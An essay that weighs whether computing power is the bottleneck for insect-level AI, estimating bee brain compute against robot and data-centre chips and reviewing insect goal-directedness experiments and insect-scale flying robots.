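A former Open Philanthropy intern who posts as guicost applied the method to the honeybee in a comparison of bees and image classifiers. A bee has about 10^6 neurons and 10^9 synapses. The other inputs are Carlsmith's, and each central value is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
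| FLOP per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All synapses (FLOP/s) | 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All neurons (FLOP/s) | 10^8 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^12 |

The high figure is about 5,500 times the low one, so the central figure is only a rough guide. The central figure for a bee is about a hundred-thousandth of the computing a human brain needs, which is also about the ratio of their neuron counts.

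The table assumes that bee neurons work like human ones, which is very uncertain according to guicost. The assumed firing rate has a fairly limited effect on the estimates. If bee neurons fired ten times a second on average, the central estimate would rise about eightfold, to 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the high estimate would double.

The table also leaves out learning, during which synapses change. Carlsmith reports that the standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computing needed to run them, and that one elaborate model of a changing synapse might multiply it by up to thirty. Thirty times the central estimate is 4 × 10^11, which is still inside the range.

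Even the lowest estimate is two hundred times the 1 MIPS that Moravec equated with an insect's brain. A 1 MIPS machine comes close to matching only a very small insect's brain. According to *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* (de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues, 2022), the smallest flying wasps have fewer than 10,000 neurons. With Carlsmith's lowest compute figures and a bee's ratio of synapses to neurons, 10,000 neurons need about 2 × 10^6 FLOP/s.

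### Chips in robots and data centres

Many small robots carry a microcontroller, a simple computer on a single chip. De Croon and colleagues give the example of the STM32F4, which runs at 168 million clock ticks a second on about 0.4 watts. At one FLOP per tick, it would reach 1.7 × 10^8 FLOP/s, just under the lowest estimate for a bee.

Larger robots can carry a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once. Nvidia's Jetson TX2, an older module, weighs 85 grams and draws 7.5 watts. Nvidia rates it at 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, slightly above the highest estimate for a bee. Nvidia rates the newer Jetson AGX Thor, which is made for humanoid robots and draws 40 to 130 watts, at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

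Thor's rating is for four-bit numbers, which are very coarse, and Carlsmith guesses that imitating a synapse takes about eight bits. The rating also assumes ideal conditions that real programs seldom meet. But even a tenth of the rating would be more than 10,000 times the central estimate for a bee.

Data-centre chips exceed an insect brain's estimated needs by a wider margin. In 2020 Carlsmith put the V100, which cost around $10,000, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's specifications for the newer B200 come to about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at eight-bit precision.

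By this arithmetic, one robot module already has the computing power that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a human brain. That is a reason to be cautious about the arithmetic, and Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s is often not what limits a brain simulation. A computer also has to store the strength of every synapse and fetch it when needed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain whose synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step.

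At one byte per synapse, a bee's brain needs about a gigabyte of memory and a human's needs between 100 and 1,000 terabytes. Thor has 128 gigabytes, which is plenty for a bee's brain but at least several hundred times too little for a human's. The microcontroller has 192 kilobytes, about five thousand times too little for a bee's brain, although it nearly reached the lowest estimate for speed. For insects, the second premise therefore looks sound if the robot can carry a graphics processor, but doubtful if it can carry only a microcontroller.

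### Whether neurons are more complicated than this

The most serious challenge to these figures comes from a study of a single neuron. David Beniaguev and colleagues took a detailed computer model of a cell from the mammalian cortex, fed it random signals through more than a thousand synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. To predict these accurately, the networks needed seven layers in the 2020 version of the study, which Carlsmith discusses, and five to eight in the published version.

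Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network does about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, more than the central estimate for an entire bee. If each of a bee's million neurons needed such a network, the brain would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Thor's rating and more than four times the B200's. The second premise would then be false for every robot that carries its own computer, though a small rack of data-centre chips could still provide that much computing.

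There are good reasons not to go that far. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, since they had not found the smallest possible one. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, and when they removed its effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The cell was also a mammal's, so the result gives little direct evidence about bees.

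The study also shows how much computing it takes to predict a neuron exactly, which can be much more than it takes to do the neuron's job. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its branches and cell body seem to do a few steps of ordinary mathematics, such as taking a logarithm and multiplying. A program can do the same steps directly, without imitating the cell's chemistry. De Croon and colleagues describe models of this neuron that need little enough computing to run on mobile robots, and a flying robot that controlled its landings with only 35 artificial spiking neurons. Neither example shows that every neuron in a bee can be simplified this much, and researchers may have understood these circuits first because they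 are simple.

Counting synapses only when a spike arrives may give too low an estimate, because many brain simulations update every synapse at every step. For a bee, at a thousand steps a second, that means 10^12 updates a second, or between 10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's figures. Thor could do the arithmetic, but it would have to fetch about a terabyte of synapse strengths every second, roughly four times what its memory can supply according to Nvidia's specifications. Carlsmith treats updating every synapse at every step as an engineering problem, because a silent synapse needs no computing as long as its strength stays the same. If he is wrong about that, memory bandwidth would limit the robot before its processor did.

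Physics puts a rough ceiling on how much computing a brain can do, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. This is one reason Carlsmith doubts that a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. A brain running on 5 milliwatts has a four-thousandth of the power, so its ceiling would be about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The seven-layer estimate for a bee is below that, so energy alone doesn't rule it out.

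### Power and weight

An insect's brain uses only a few milliwatts. The TX2 draws more than a thousand times as much power and, at 85 grams, weighs as much as several hundred honeybees. A bee-sized robot can't lift it, let alone a battery to run it. For such robots the second premise is false in practice, and hardware may well be the bottleneck.

The problem is mostly size. By the central estimate, a bee brain running on 5 milliwatts does the equivalent of 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. Thor is rated at about six times that. The bee estimate is so uncertain that either could be more efficient, but chips no longer seem far less efficient than brains. However, nobody sells a 5-milliwatt version of Thor, so the insect argument is stronger for a walking robot the size of a dog than for one the size of an insect.

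De Croon and colleagues accept that onboard computing is a considerable obstacle for small robots. They don't expect faster chips to remove it soon, because transistors are shrinking more slowly than they used to. They recommend copying the ways insects get by with less computing.

Navigation is the main example. A typical robot builds a detailed three-dimensional map, which can take hundreds of megabytes for one room. An ant seems to remember views along its route and head in whichever direction looks most familiar. A robot using a related method outdoors followed paths of about 100 metres with 3 megabytes of memory per kilometre. In another study, a swarm of tiny drones, each with only an STM32F4 microcontroller for computing, found the source of a gas leak in a cluttered space.

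Some of the ant's saving in computing comes from its body. It compares directions by turning on the spot and looking, while a robot might use computing to rotate a stored image. Insects also have eyes that see nearly all round them and respond very quickly, while an ordinary robot camera takes 30 pictures a second of a narrow view. Estimates of the bee's brain leave out these advantages, so a robot with worse eyes and a clumsier body may need more FLOP/s than the bee to do the same thing.

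Neuromorphic chips, which imitate spiking neurons, could help because they do little work when few neurons fire and so can run on very little power. Intel's Loihi chip ran the 35-neuron landing controller 265,000 times a second. But de Croon and colleagues say that engineers still don't know how to make spiking networks learn reliably, or how to connect the chips to sensors and motors without losing the power savings. They also warn against simply moving existing programs onto new chips. In their view the algorithm must also be efficient, so software is part of the problem even where hardware is most limited.

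### Evolution as a training cost

All these figures are for the compute needed to run a system, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. For a bee, the counterpart of training is evolution's search for the brain's wiring.

Insects branched off from other animals about 480 million years ago. As a lower figure, a single bee brain running continuously since then would do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15,000 times the training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP used in the thought experiment about 1997. This counts only one brain, but evolution acted on enormous numbers of them in parallel.

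In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the number of animals alive at any moment and the rate at which a typical one computes. The result was about 10^41 FLOP, more than a trillion times what any developer has used to train a model. The estimate is for the evolution of humans rather than bees, but insects also descend from most of those early animals.

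If engineers had to repeat anything like that search, hardware would be by far the main bottleneck, no matter how fast the robot's own chip was.

But engineers have large advantages over evolution. Natural selection depends on almost nothing in an animal's life except how many offspring it leaves, while a training program can use every mistake to calculate which connections to change. Engineers can also copy from animals, as the locust and ant examples show. Most of the computing in Cotra's total took place in animals going about their ordinary lives, and it helped the search very little. Her figure is better read as an amount that would surely be enough than as a forecast of how much will be needed.

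The evolution argument gives only an upper limit on the computing needed. The actual amount could be almost anywhere below that limit, so the argument can't establish that hardware is the bottleneck. One reader of guicost's post also objected that Cotra's approach assumes somebody will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is affordable.

### Simulated worms and flies

Copying a nervous system neuron by neuron would avoid the search. It would also directly test whether computing power is the obstacle, because existing hardware has plenty for the smallest animals.

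The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them, its connectome, since 1986. Even with the computationally demanding Hodgkin–Huxley equations, simulating all the neurons takes only about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any laptop can supply. If each neuron required the seven-layer network, the total would be 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which a single graphics card can supply.

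Yet three decades later, nobody had convincingly simulated the worm. OpenWorm, a project that tries to simulate the animal from its cells up, was by its own account not yet halfway there when Brooks (2017) used it to mock predictions that people would soon upload their minds. Carlsmith (2020) reported that, according to Stephen Larson, who works on the project, no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. OpenWorm has a simulated body that wriggles through liquid when a program drives its muscles in a rhythm, but a real worm also searches for food, avoids danger and learns from experience.

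Carlsmith concludes that computing power (FLOP/s) doesn't seem to be the main barrier to simulating a worm's nervous system. The connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next. It also leaves out the chemicals that spread between cells and change how whole circuits behave. Both are hard to measure in a living worm.

More data might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old microprocessor completely and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. They could record and alter anything in it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

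This is strong evidence that hardware isn't holding back worm simulation. It is weaker evidence about AI, because copying an animal requires facts about that animal that an engineer doesn't need just to build a robot that can find its way home.

Simulated flies have advanced further. When de Croon and colleagues wrote in 2022, the best map of an adult fruit fly's brain covered about 25,000 neurons in the centre. By 2024, a connectome covered the whole adult brain, with well over 100,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

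Each neuron in their model is about as simple as a spiking neuron can be. Its voltage rises or falls with incoming signals and leaks away over time, and the neuron spikes when the voltage crosses a threshold. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and used each neuron's likely chemical messenger to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Carlsmith quotes estimates of at most 13,000 FLOP/s for a neuron of this kind, so 125,000 of them need at most about 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and hardware was again no obstacle.

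When Shiu and colleagues then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that a fly uses to start feeding. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding, and the researchers confirmed predictions by activating those neurons with light in real flies. When they stimulated the model's touch-sensing neurons from the antennae, the activity spread to a grooming circuit.

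That is a surprising amount to get from a wiring diagram and a very crude model of a neuron, and it counts against the view that simulating each cell takes a deep network. But the model has no body, so it never feeds or grooms. It doesn't learn, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. It follows a signal from the senses to the muscles, which is only a small part of what a fly's brain does.

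In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed fly body in a physics simulator, including the forces of air on its wings and the grip of its feet. The simulated fly walks and flies along complicated paths much as a real fly does, and it can steer by sight. But it is controlled by ordinary artificial neural networks rather than a model of the fly's brain, and these networks needed a great deal of trial and error in simulation to learn to reproduce the movements of real flies.

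An obvious next step is to let the brain model drive the body. But the brain's connectome stops at the neck, and the neurons that move the legs and wings are in a separate nerve cord, roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A programmer can bridge this gap by treating activity in certain brain neurons as a command such as "walk" or "turn left", and sending that command to a controller trained to move six legs. The result may look very much like a living fly, though most of its skill would come from the controller.

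A simple check would be to shuffle the connections in the brain model and run it again. If the fly still walks up to the sugar and eats, the copied brain contributed very little to this behavior.

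## What goal-directed behaviour is and what insects can do

A simulated fly that walks up to a drop of sugar and eats it may only be reacting to one signal after another, even if it looks as if it wants the sugar. The third premise of the insect argument, that no robot matches an insect's goal-directed behaviour, rests on the assumption that real insects do more than react to signals in this way.

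Several kinds of behaviour can look goal-directed. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus. For example, a hungry honeybee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. A thermostat uses what engineers call set-point control. It compares the room's temperature with a target temperature and runs the heating until the room reaches the target. Behaviour can also serve a function, meaning that animals have it because it helped their ancestors survive and breed. Reflexes and set-point control often serve a function, but knowing the function only explains why a behaviour evolved, not what happens inside the animal when it acts.

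In the strict sense, behaviour is goal-directed only if the animal combines knowledge of what its action causes with the value of that result. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* sets out this definition, which comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine.

### Testing for goals

Psychologists developed a test for each part of this definition, mostly with rats. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the devaluation test, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets the rat eat as many pellets as it likes and offers it the lever and the chain again. If the rat is working for a result it values, it should now prefer the chain. General tiredness can't explain that preference, because it would affect both actions.

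During this test, neither action brings any reward. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which a researcher, Adams, used a drug that causes nausea to put animals off their reward. If pressing the lever had still produced the reward, even an animal acting purely from habit could have learned to stop, because it would have kept getting something it now disliked. With no reward, the animals could only use what they already knew. Those with moderate training pressed the lever less.

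The contingency test changes what the action causes. Once a rat has learned to press for food, the experimenter starts delivering the same food whether or not the rat presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets it, and rats press less.

An action has to pass both tests to count as goal-directed. A thermostat seems to pass the devaluation test, since it stops calling for heat when somebody lowers its target temperature. But if somebody disconnects the boiler, the thermostat keeps calling for heat indefinitely, because it can't learn whether its signal warms the room.

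An animal can fail a devaluation test and still be capable of goal-directed behaviour. Rats that have pressed a lever for long enough tend to keep pressing out of habit, even for food they no longer want, so an animal may fail because of how long it was trained. The experimenter may also have done too little to spoil the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits in this way.

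### A moth at a lamp

In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed wild insects around lamps and tracked moths and dragonflies with motion capture in a tent two metres wide. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. They rarely flew straight at it, although a moth circling a lamp seems to be trying to reach it.

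The sky has been the brightest thing in view for nearly all of the history of insect flight, even at night. An insect that keeps its back to the brightest area therefore stays level. Near a lamp, the same response tips it sideways. Common darter dragonflies usually banked by about 12 degrees under light from the ceiling, but by about 44 degrees near a lamp. A banked insect keeps turning towards the lamp, so it circles. An insect that passes directly over the lamp may flip upside down and dive into the ground.

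Insects flew normally beneath a white sheet that Fabian and colleagues lit to glow like the sky. When ultraviolet light came from below, honeybees and most of the other small insects tipped over soon after take-off and crashed, but fruit flies did not.

This is set-point control, and it serves an important function. The insect keeps correcting its tilt towards a target that no longer shows which way is up, even when the correction makes it crash. "Flying towards a light" is a poor description of what most of these insects were doing, though it is one of the simple behaviours Moravec may have had in mind when he compared machines with insects.

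### A wasp at its nest

A digger wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside to inspect the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In one story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter moves the cricket forty times in a row, and she does the same thing each time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of mindless routine, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" from the wasp's name, *Sphex*.

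Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few tries, but he treated them as exceptions. Around 1900 George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American wasp. On two occasions it gave up the extra inspections after four removals, and on another after seven. The modern version leaves out the Peckhams' result, although the popular book it probably comes from mentioned that result in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

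The most careful experiment Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, and ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in from one of the new places. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in carelessly. In some species, the visit also lets the wasp turn round inside the burrow so that she can grip the prey properly.

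So the wasps are less rigid than the story suggests, but this doesn't make them goal-directed in the strict sense. A wasp that stops inspecting after four tries may have worked out that another look is pointless, or her response may have weakened with repetition. Another that inspects fifteen times may be stuck in a routine or doing something worthwhile each time. The experiment tests neither part of Dickinson and Balleine's definition, because moving the cricket doesn't make a safe nest less valuable or stop an inspection from revealing a blockage.

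A species from the same family of wasps, studied by Gerard Baerends in the 1930s, provides better evidence of flexibility. The wasp looks after several nests at once. Each morning she visits a nest without bringing food, and the number of caterpillars she later brings depends on how many she found there and how far the larva had grown. Baerends changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that what she found on a single visit could guide what she did for the rest of the day and even the next one. A simple reflex can't explain this, because she has to remember the state of each nest.

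### How an ant finds its way home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for dead insects on the salt pans of Tunisia. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, a winding search can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour. Yet once the ant finds food, it heads back almost directly. It has few landmarks to help it and instead uses path integration, keeping a running record of how far it has gone and in which direction. It gets direction mainly from the pattern of light in the sky, and distance largely by counting its strides.

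Suppose an ant makes three straight runs. A run of length d at an angle θ clockwise from north takes it d × sin θ to the east and d × cos θ to the north. Negative numbers mean west or south.

| Run | Length | Angle from north | Metres east | Metres north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 0° | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 m | 90° | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 m | 150° | 10 | −17.3 |
| Total | 90 m | | 50 | 12.7 |

The ant has walked 90 metres and is now 50 metres east and 12.7 metres north of its nest. By Pythagoras, the distance home is √(50² + 12.7²), or about 51.6 metres. The nest lies about 14 degrees south of due west.

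A program needs only two running totals and a little trigonometry to do this, and ants may use something even simpler. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, found that ants only approximate the vector sum, which produces small but systematic errors. An ant that reaches the end of its calculated route without finding the nest searches in widening loops, and it covers a larger area after longer journeys.

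When an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and puts it down at the nest entrance, the ant doesn't go in, even though it can smell the nest and other ants from the colony are running in and out. It runs off in the direction that would have taken it home from the food (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024, *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*). The ant in the example would end up about 52 metres away, on the far side of the nest, because only being inside the nest resets its record to zero. This looks much more like set-point control than like the behaviour of an animal that wants to be home and recognises that it has arrived.

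Ants also remember the way to food, and they can use this memory more flexibly. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants in narrow channels that blocked their view of everything but a strip of sky. One channel led to feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and another led to feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest at 45 degrees to the first. The ants had never walked directly between the feeders. If A is due north of the nest and B is north-east, their coordinates in metres are (0, 4.5) and about (4.03, 4.03). Subtracting A from B gives (4.03, −0.47), so B is about 4.1 metres from A, almost due east.

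The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel at A that led left and right. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. Random choices would produce a split that uneven only once or twice in a hundred experiments. Among 17 ants that knew only feeder A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other.

The ants' mistakes are even better evidence. A narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, so the researchers could calculate where each ant would expect B to be. The ants' searching peaked closer to those places than to B's real position. They seem to have used stored distances and directions, as the vector calculation requires. But a third of the ants went the wrong way at first, and the channel gave them only two directions to choose from.

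Heading for B when A is empty is closer to goal-directed behaviour than running past one's own nest. It still isn't proof, since the ant could be following a rule such as "if there is no food here, try the other place". One test would be to spoil the food from B while the ant is in its nest, and see whether it still goes to B when A is empty.

### Thirsty crickets and choosy bees

Researchers have done something close to this with crickets. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned that a certain smell came with water. After four pairings on one day, they sought out the smell, but they showed no significant preference for it if they were allowed to drink their fill before the test. Crickets given four pairings a day for three days sought out the smell even after drinking their fill.

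Weak devaluation probably does not explain the second result, because the same drink stopped crickets that had less training. The change resembles how a rat's lever-pressing becomes a habit. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have the full effect, so the training has to be spread out. Honeybees that had linked a smell with sugar also responded less after the sugar was paired with bitter quinine, and fruit flies responded less to smells linked with sugar or water once they had consumed enough of it.

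These insects come close to passing the devaluation test, but the crickets had learned that a smell predicts water, not that an action produces it. Their behaviour also has a simpler explanation than weighing up the value of a drink. In Mizunami's model, a newly learned smell can trigger a response only when certain neurons are active, and a full stomach keeps them inactive. A robot could have a similar switch that blocks "go to charger" when its battery is full. The honeybee result is harder to explain this way, because the quinine changed the value of sugar without making the bees less hungry. None of these experiments is a contingency test.

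This helps with the case of a honeybee choosing among flower patches. A bee that leaves an exhausted patch for a richer one seems to be comparing goals, but it may only be keeping a score for each patch and adjusting it after every visit:

new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the bee got and what it expected, and α sets how quickly the bee learns. Suppose clover scores 8, thyme scores 3, and α is 0.5. If the clover is empty, its score falls to 4 after one visit and 2 after a second, so the bee switches to thyme. Mizunami reports evidence that crickets learn from prediction errors, so insects could plausibly use such a rule. A bee following it could forage very well without knowing what its actions cause.

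The two kinds of bee would behave differently if the clover's nectar lost its value to them before their next visit. A bee that only keeps scores would have to visit the clover again to find out, but a goal-directed bee could stay away from the start, because it would connect flying to the clover with nectar it no longer wants. To test contingency, an experimenter could supply equally good nectar whether or not the bee visited the clover, and see whether its visits declined.

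### What bees can learn

Bees also learn things that can't be stored as a score for each flower. The neurobiologist Martin Giurfa reviews the evidence in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025). In a test of sameness, a free-flying honeybee sees a pattern at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze, then chooses between two patterns inside. It gets sugar only if it picks the one it has just seen. The pattern at the entrance keeps changing, so the bee can't succeed by learning that one pattern is good.

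Bees trained with blue and yellow could then match black-and-white stripes they had never seen, and bees trained with stripes could match colours. Bees also transferred the matching rule between smells and sights. Other bees learned to choose whichever pattern differed from the sample. A bee remembers the sample for about five seconds, so it has to choose quickly.

Bees can also match pictures by the number of items they contain. They succeeded with two or three items, even when the colours, shapes and arrangements were new, but did worse with four. In another experiment, bees learned to choose the smaller of two numbers between one and four. Given a choice between one item and a blank picture, they chose the blank, as if they treated zero as less than one. They chose the blank more reliably when the alternative was six items than when it was one.

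Bees also learned to use the colour of the shapes in a picture as an instruction. If the shapes were blue, the bees had to choose a picture with one more shape, and if the shapes were yellow, a picture with one fewer. The bees applied these rules to new numbers of shapes.

These results are easy to overinterpret. A bee that prefers plainer pictures will choose a blank one without any idea of zero. The experimenters designed their pictures to rule out such simple cues, but ruling out all of them at once is hard, because adding shapes to a picture nearly always changes something else about it. A bee that is supposed to add one to the sample can also succeed by choosing any picture with more shapes than the sample, whenever the wrong picture doesn't have more. Bees that had learned to match a symbol to a number couldn't match the number back to the symbol, which a child who understood the symbol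 would find easy.

The sameness experiments are more convincing, because the new patterns had nothing obvious in common with the old ones except the rule.

Some of the best evidence about goals in insects comes from a 2017 experiment in which Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. Bees that had watched a trained bee learned better than bees that had seen a hidden magnet move the ball. The trained bee always moved the furthest ball, because the researchers had fixed the nearer ones in place. When the bees that had watched it were tested with all the balls free to move, they usually moved the nearest one.

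They seem to have learned what had to happen to the ball and found an easier way to do it, since they didn't simply copy the movement. An attraction to balls and to the centre, followed by some trial and error, might explain part of this, but the behaviour is still hard to describe as a reflex.

Bees may need less brainpower for all this than one would expect, partly because they move while they look. In 2025 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues published a computer model of how a bee recognises patterns. As the bee flies slowly past a pattern, light and dark areas sweep across its eye, so a flat shape becomes a sequence of signals. In the model, simulated neurons adjust to these sequences without any reward, and each learns to respond to edges at a certain angle. Only a few neurons are active at a time, which makes it easy for a small network to learn which activity goes with sugar.

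The model was better at telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign when it scanned only the lower half of each, as real bees do. That half has one upright bar in a plus sign and two slanting bars in a multiplication sign, so a short scan picks up the difference and skips the rest. If bees' brains work like this, which the model doesn't prove, a robot that analyses whole still pictures may need much more computing than a bee for the same task.

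### What "insect-level" should mean

An insect-level robot should match a particular insect on at least six abilities, most of which don't require goals in the strict sense.

| Ability | Example | Does it need strict goal-directedness? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable movement | A fly stays upright and corrects unwanted turns | No, set-point control is enough |
| Navigation | A desert ant gets home after a long search | No for going home, possibly for choosing among remembered places |
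| Foraging choices | A bee leaves a poor patch for a richer one | No if it learns from its own visits, yes if it avoids a patch because it knows the result has lost its value |
| Fast learning | A cricket prefers a smell after one pairing with water | No |
| Recovery from damage | An ant with shortened legs still walks home | No |
| Weeks of unaided survival | A solitary wasp feeds, shelters and builds nests | Unclear, though new problems may require it |

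Insects can also retain what they learn quickly. In crickets, two to four pairings of a smell with water, five minutes apart, form a memory that lasts at least four days.

Desert ants can recover from damage to their legs. Biologists trained ants to walk ten metres from their nest to a feeder, then cut off the ends of their legs, down to the middle of the shin. On the way home, the ants kept their normal gait but took shorter strides, so they began looking for the nest after about 5.75 metres. Other ants, fitted with stilts of pig bristle, went about 15 metres. The biologists then put both groups back in the nest. On their next trip to the feeder and back, the ants stopped at close to the right distance. They didn't need to understand what had happened to their legs, because they counted the same altered strides in both directions.

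Long survival is the hardest item on the list, because the animal has to do everything else while coping with weather, enemies and hunger, with nobody to repair it or put it back on its feet. A solitary wasp would be a fairer standard for this than a honeybee, because a honeybee's colony feeds and shelters it.

The third premise of the insect argument is therefore too narrow if it refers only to goal-directed behaviour in Dickinson and Balleine's sense. A short planning program can pass both of their tests in a simulated box with a lever and a chain, but passing them would bring it no closer to operating outdoors for a week.

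## How far machines match insects

Robots already match or beat insects at some of the six abilities, but nearly always with help that no insect gets. A cable may supply the robot's power, cameras around the room may track its position, or a person may change its battery. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends partly on how much help to allow.

### Flight at insect size

The most literal test is to fly a machine about as light as an insect. *Acrobatics at the insect-scale* (Kim, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that weighs 750 milligrams and measures four centimetres across. Soft artificial muscles beat its four wings 330 times a second. It turned two somersaults in 0.17 seconds, spinning at up to 7,200 degrees a second, faster than a bluebottle, the quickest insect at this manoeuvre. It also hovered for 1,000 seconds, about a hundred times longer than most robots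 under a gram had managed.

The longer flights came from better mechanics, not from better computing. In earlier designs, the plastic hinge that joins each wing to the body could tear after about 200 seconds. The plastic survives about 300,000 large bends, while resilin, the elastic protein in an insect's wing hinge, survives 300 million. At 330 beats a second, the plastic would last about 15 minutes and resilin about ten days. Kim and colleagues extended the hinge along the whole wing, which cut the stress on it more than a thousandfold in their simulation, and the artificial muscles now wear out first.

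This robot gets its electricity through a wire. Cameras track it 400 times a second, and an outside computer calculates its wing movements. The same laboratory has since improved the controller, and Kevin Chen, an engineer there, says in MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* that the robot is now comparable to insects in speed, acceleration and pitching angle. That may be a fair comparison of their bodies, but a fly also carries its own eyes, brain and fuel.

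Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) moved the sensing and computing on board in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*. Their larger version weighs 1.29 grams, including motion sensors, a height sensor, a tiny camera that measures how fast the ground slides past, and a 7-milligram microcontroller. With everything on board except the power supply, it hovered for ten seconds with a typical sideways error of about two centimetres. In other flights, lasting 15 and 30 seconds, it flew past obstacles and landed on a sunflower, but a person steered it with a joystick and an outside computer did the calculations.

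Computing power is not what keeps this robot in the laboratory. Its flight controller uses less than a quarter of one of the microcontroller's two cores. The electronics draw at most 0.12 watts in total, while the artificial muscles draw 2.04 watts. Hsiao and colleagues have not yet built a program for choosing routes, but they think one could run on the same chip because it would need to make only one or two decisions a second.

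Batteries are a much harder problem. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a battery and its electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling the weight, and that the robot would have to be 15 to 35% larger to lift them. A typical lithium battery stores about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, or 720 joules per gram. At 2.04 watts, a gram of battery would last six minutes at best, and less because the muscles would also have to lift it.

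ZME Science counts three robots weighing less than a gram that have flown without a wire, one powered by solar cells, one by a laser beam and one by a magnetic field. According to *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*, by its designers Jafferis and Helbling, the solar-powered robot gets as much lift per watt as a bee. But it has flown only briefly, under very bright lamps. The magnetic robot weighs 21 milligrams and has no sensors or controller of its own.

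Robots that carry a battery are much heavier. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes an artificial butterfly that powers itself and keeps its own balance, but its wings span about 60 centimetres. The designers could not shrink every part in proportion to the wings, because motors, circuit boards and batteries are only available down to certain sizes.

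The third premise is true of insect-sized flying robots, but their failure does little to support the insect argument. As the argument concludes, something other than computing power holds them back, but it is mostly batteries, muscles and hinges, which an AI system without a body doesn't need.

### Racing drones and walking robots

Larger robots can carry a battery and a good computer, so they are a better test of software. In 2023 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It used its own camera and a Jetson TX2, the module whose rated speed is slightly above the highest estimate for a bee's brain. Swift learned to fly by trial and error, mostly in simulation.

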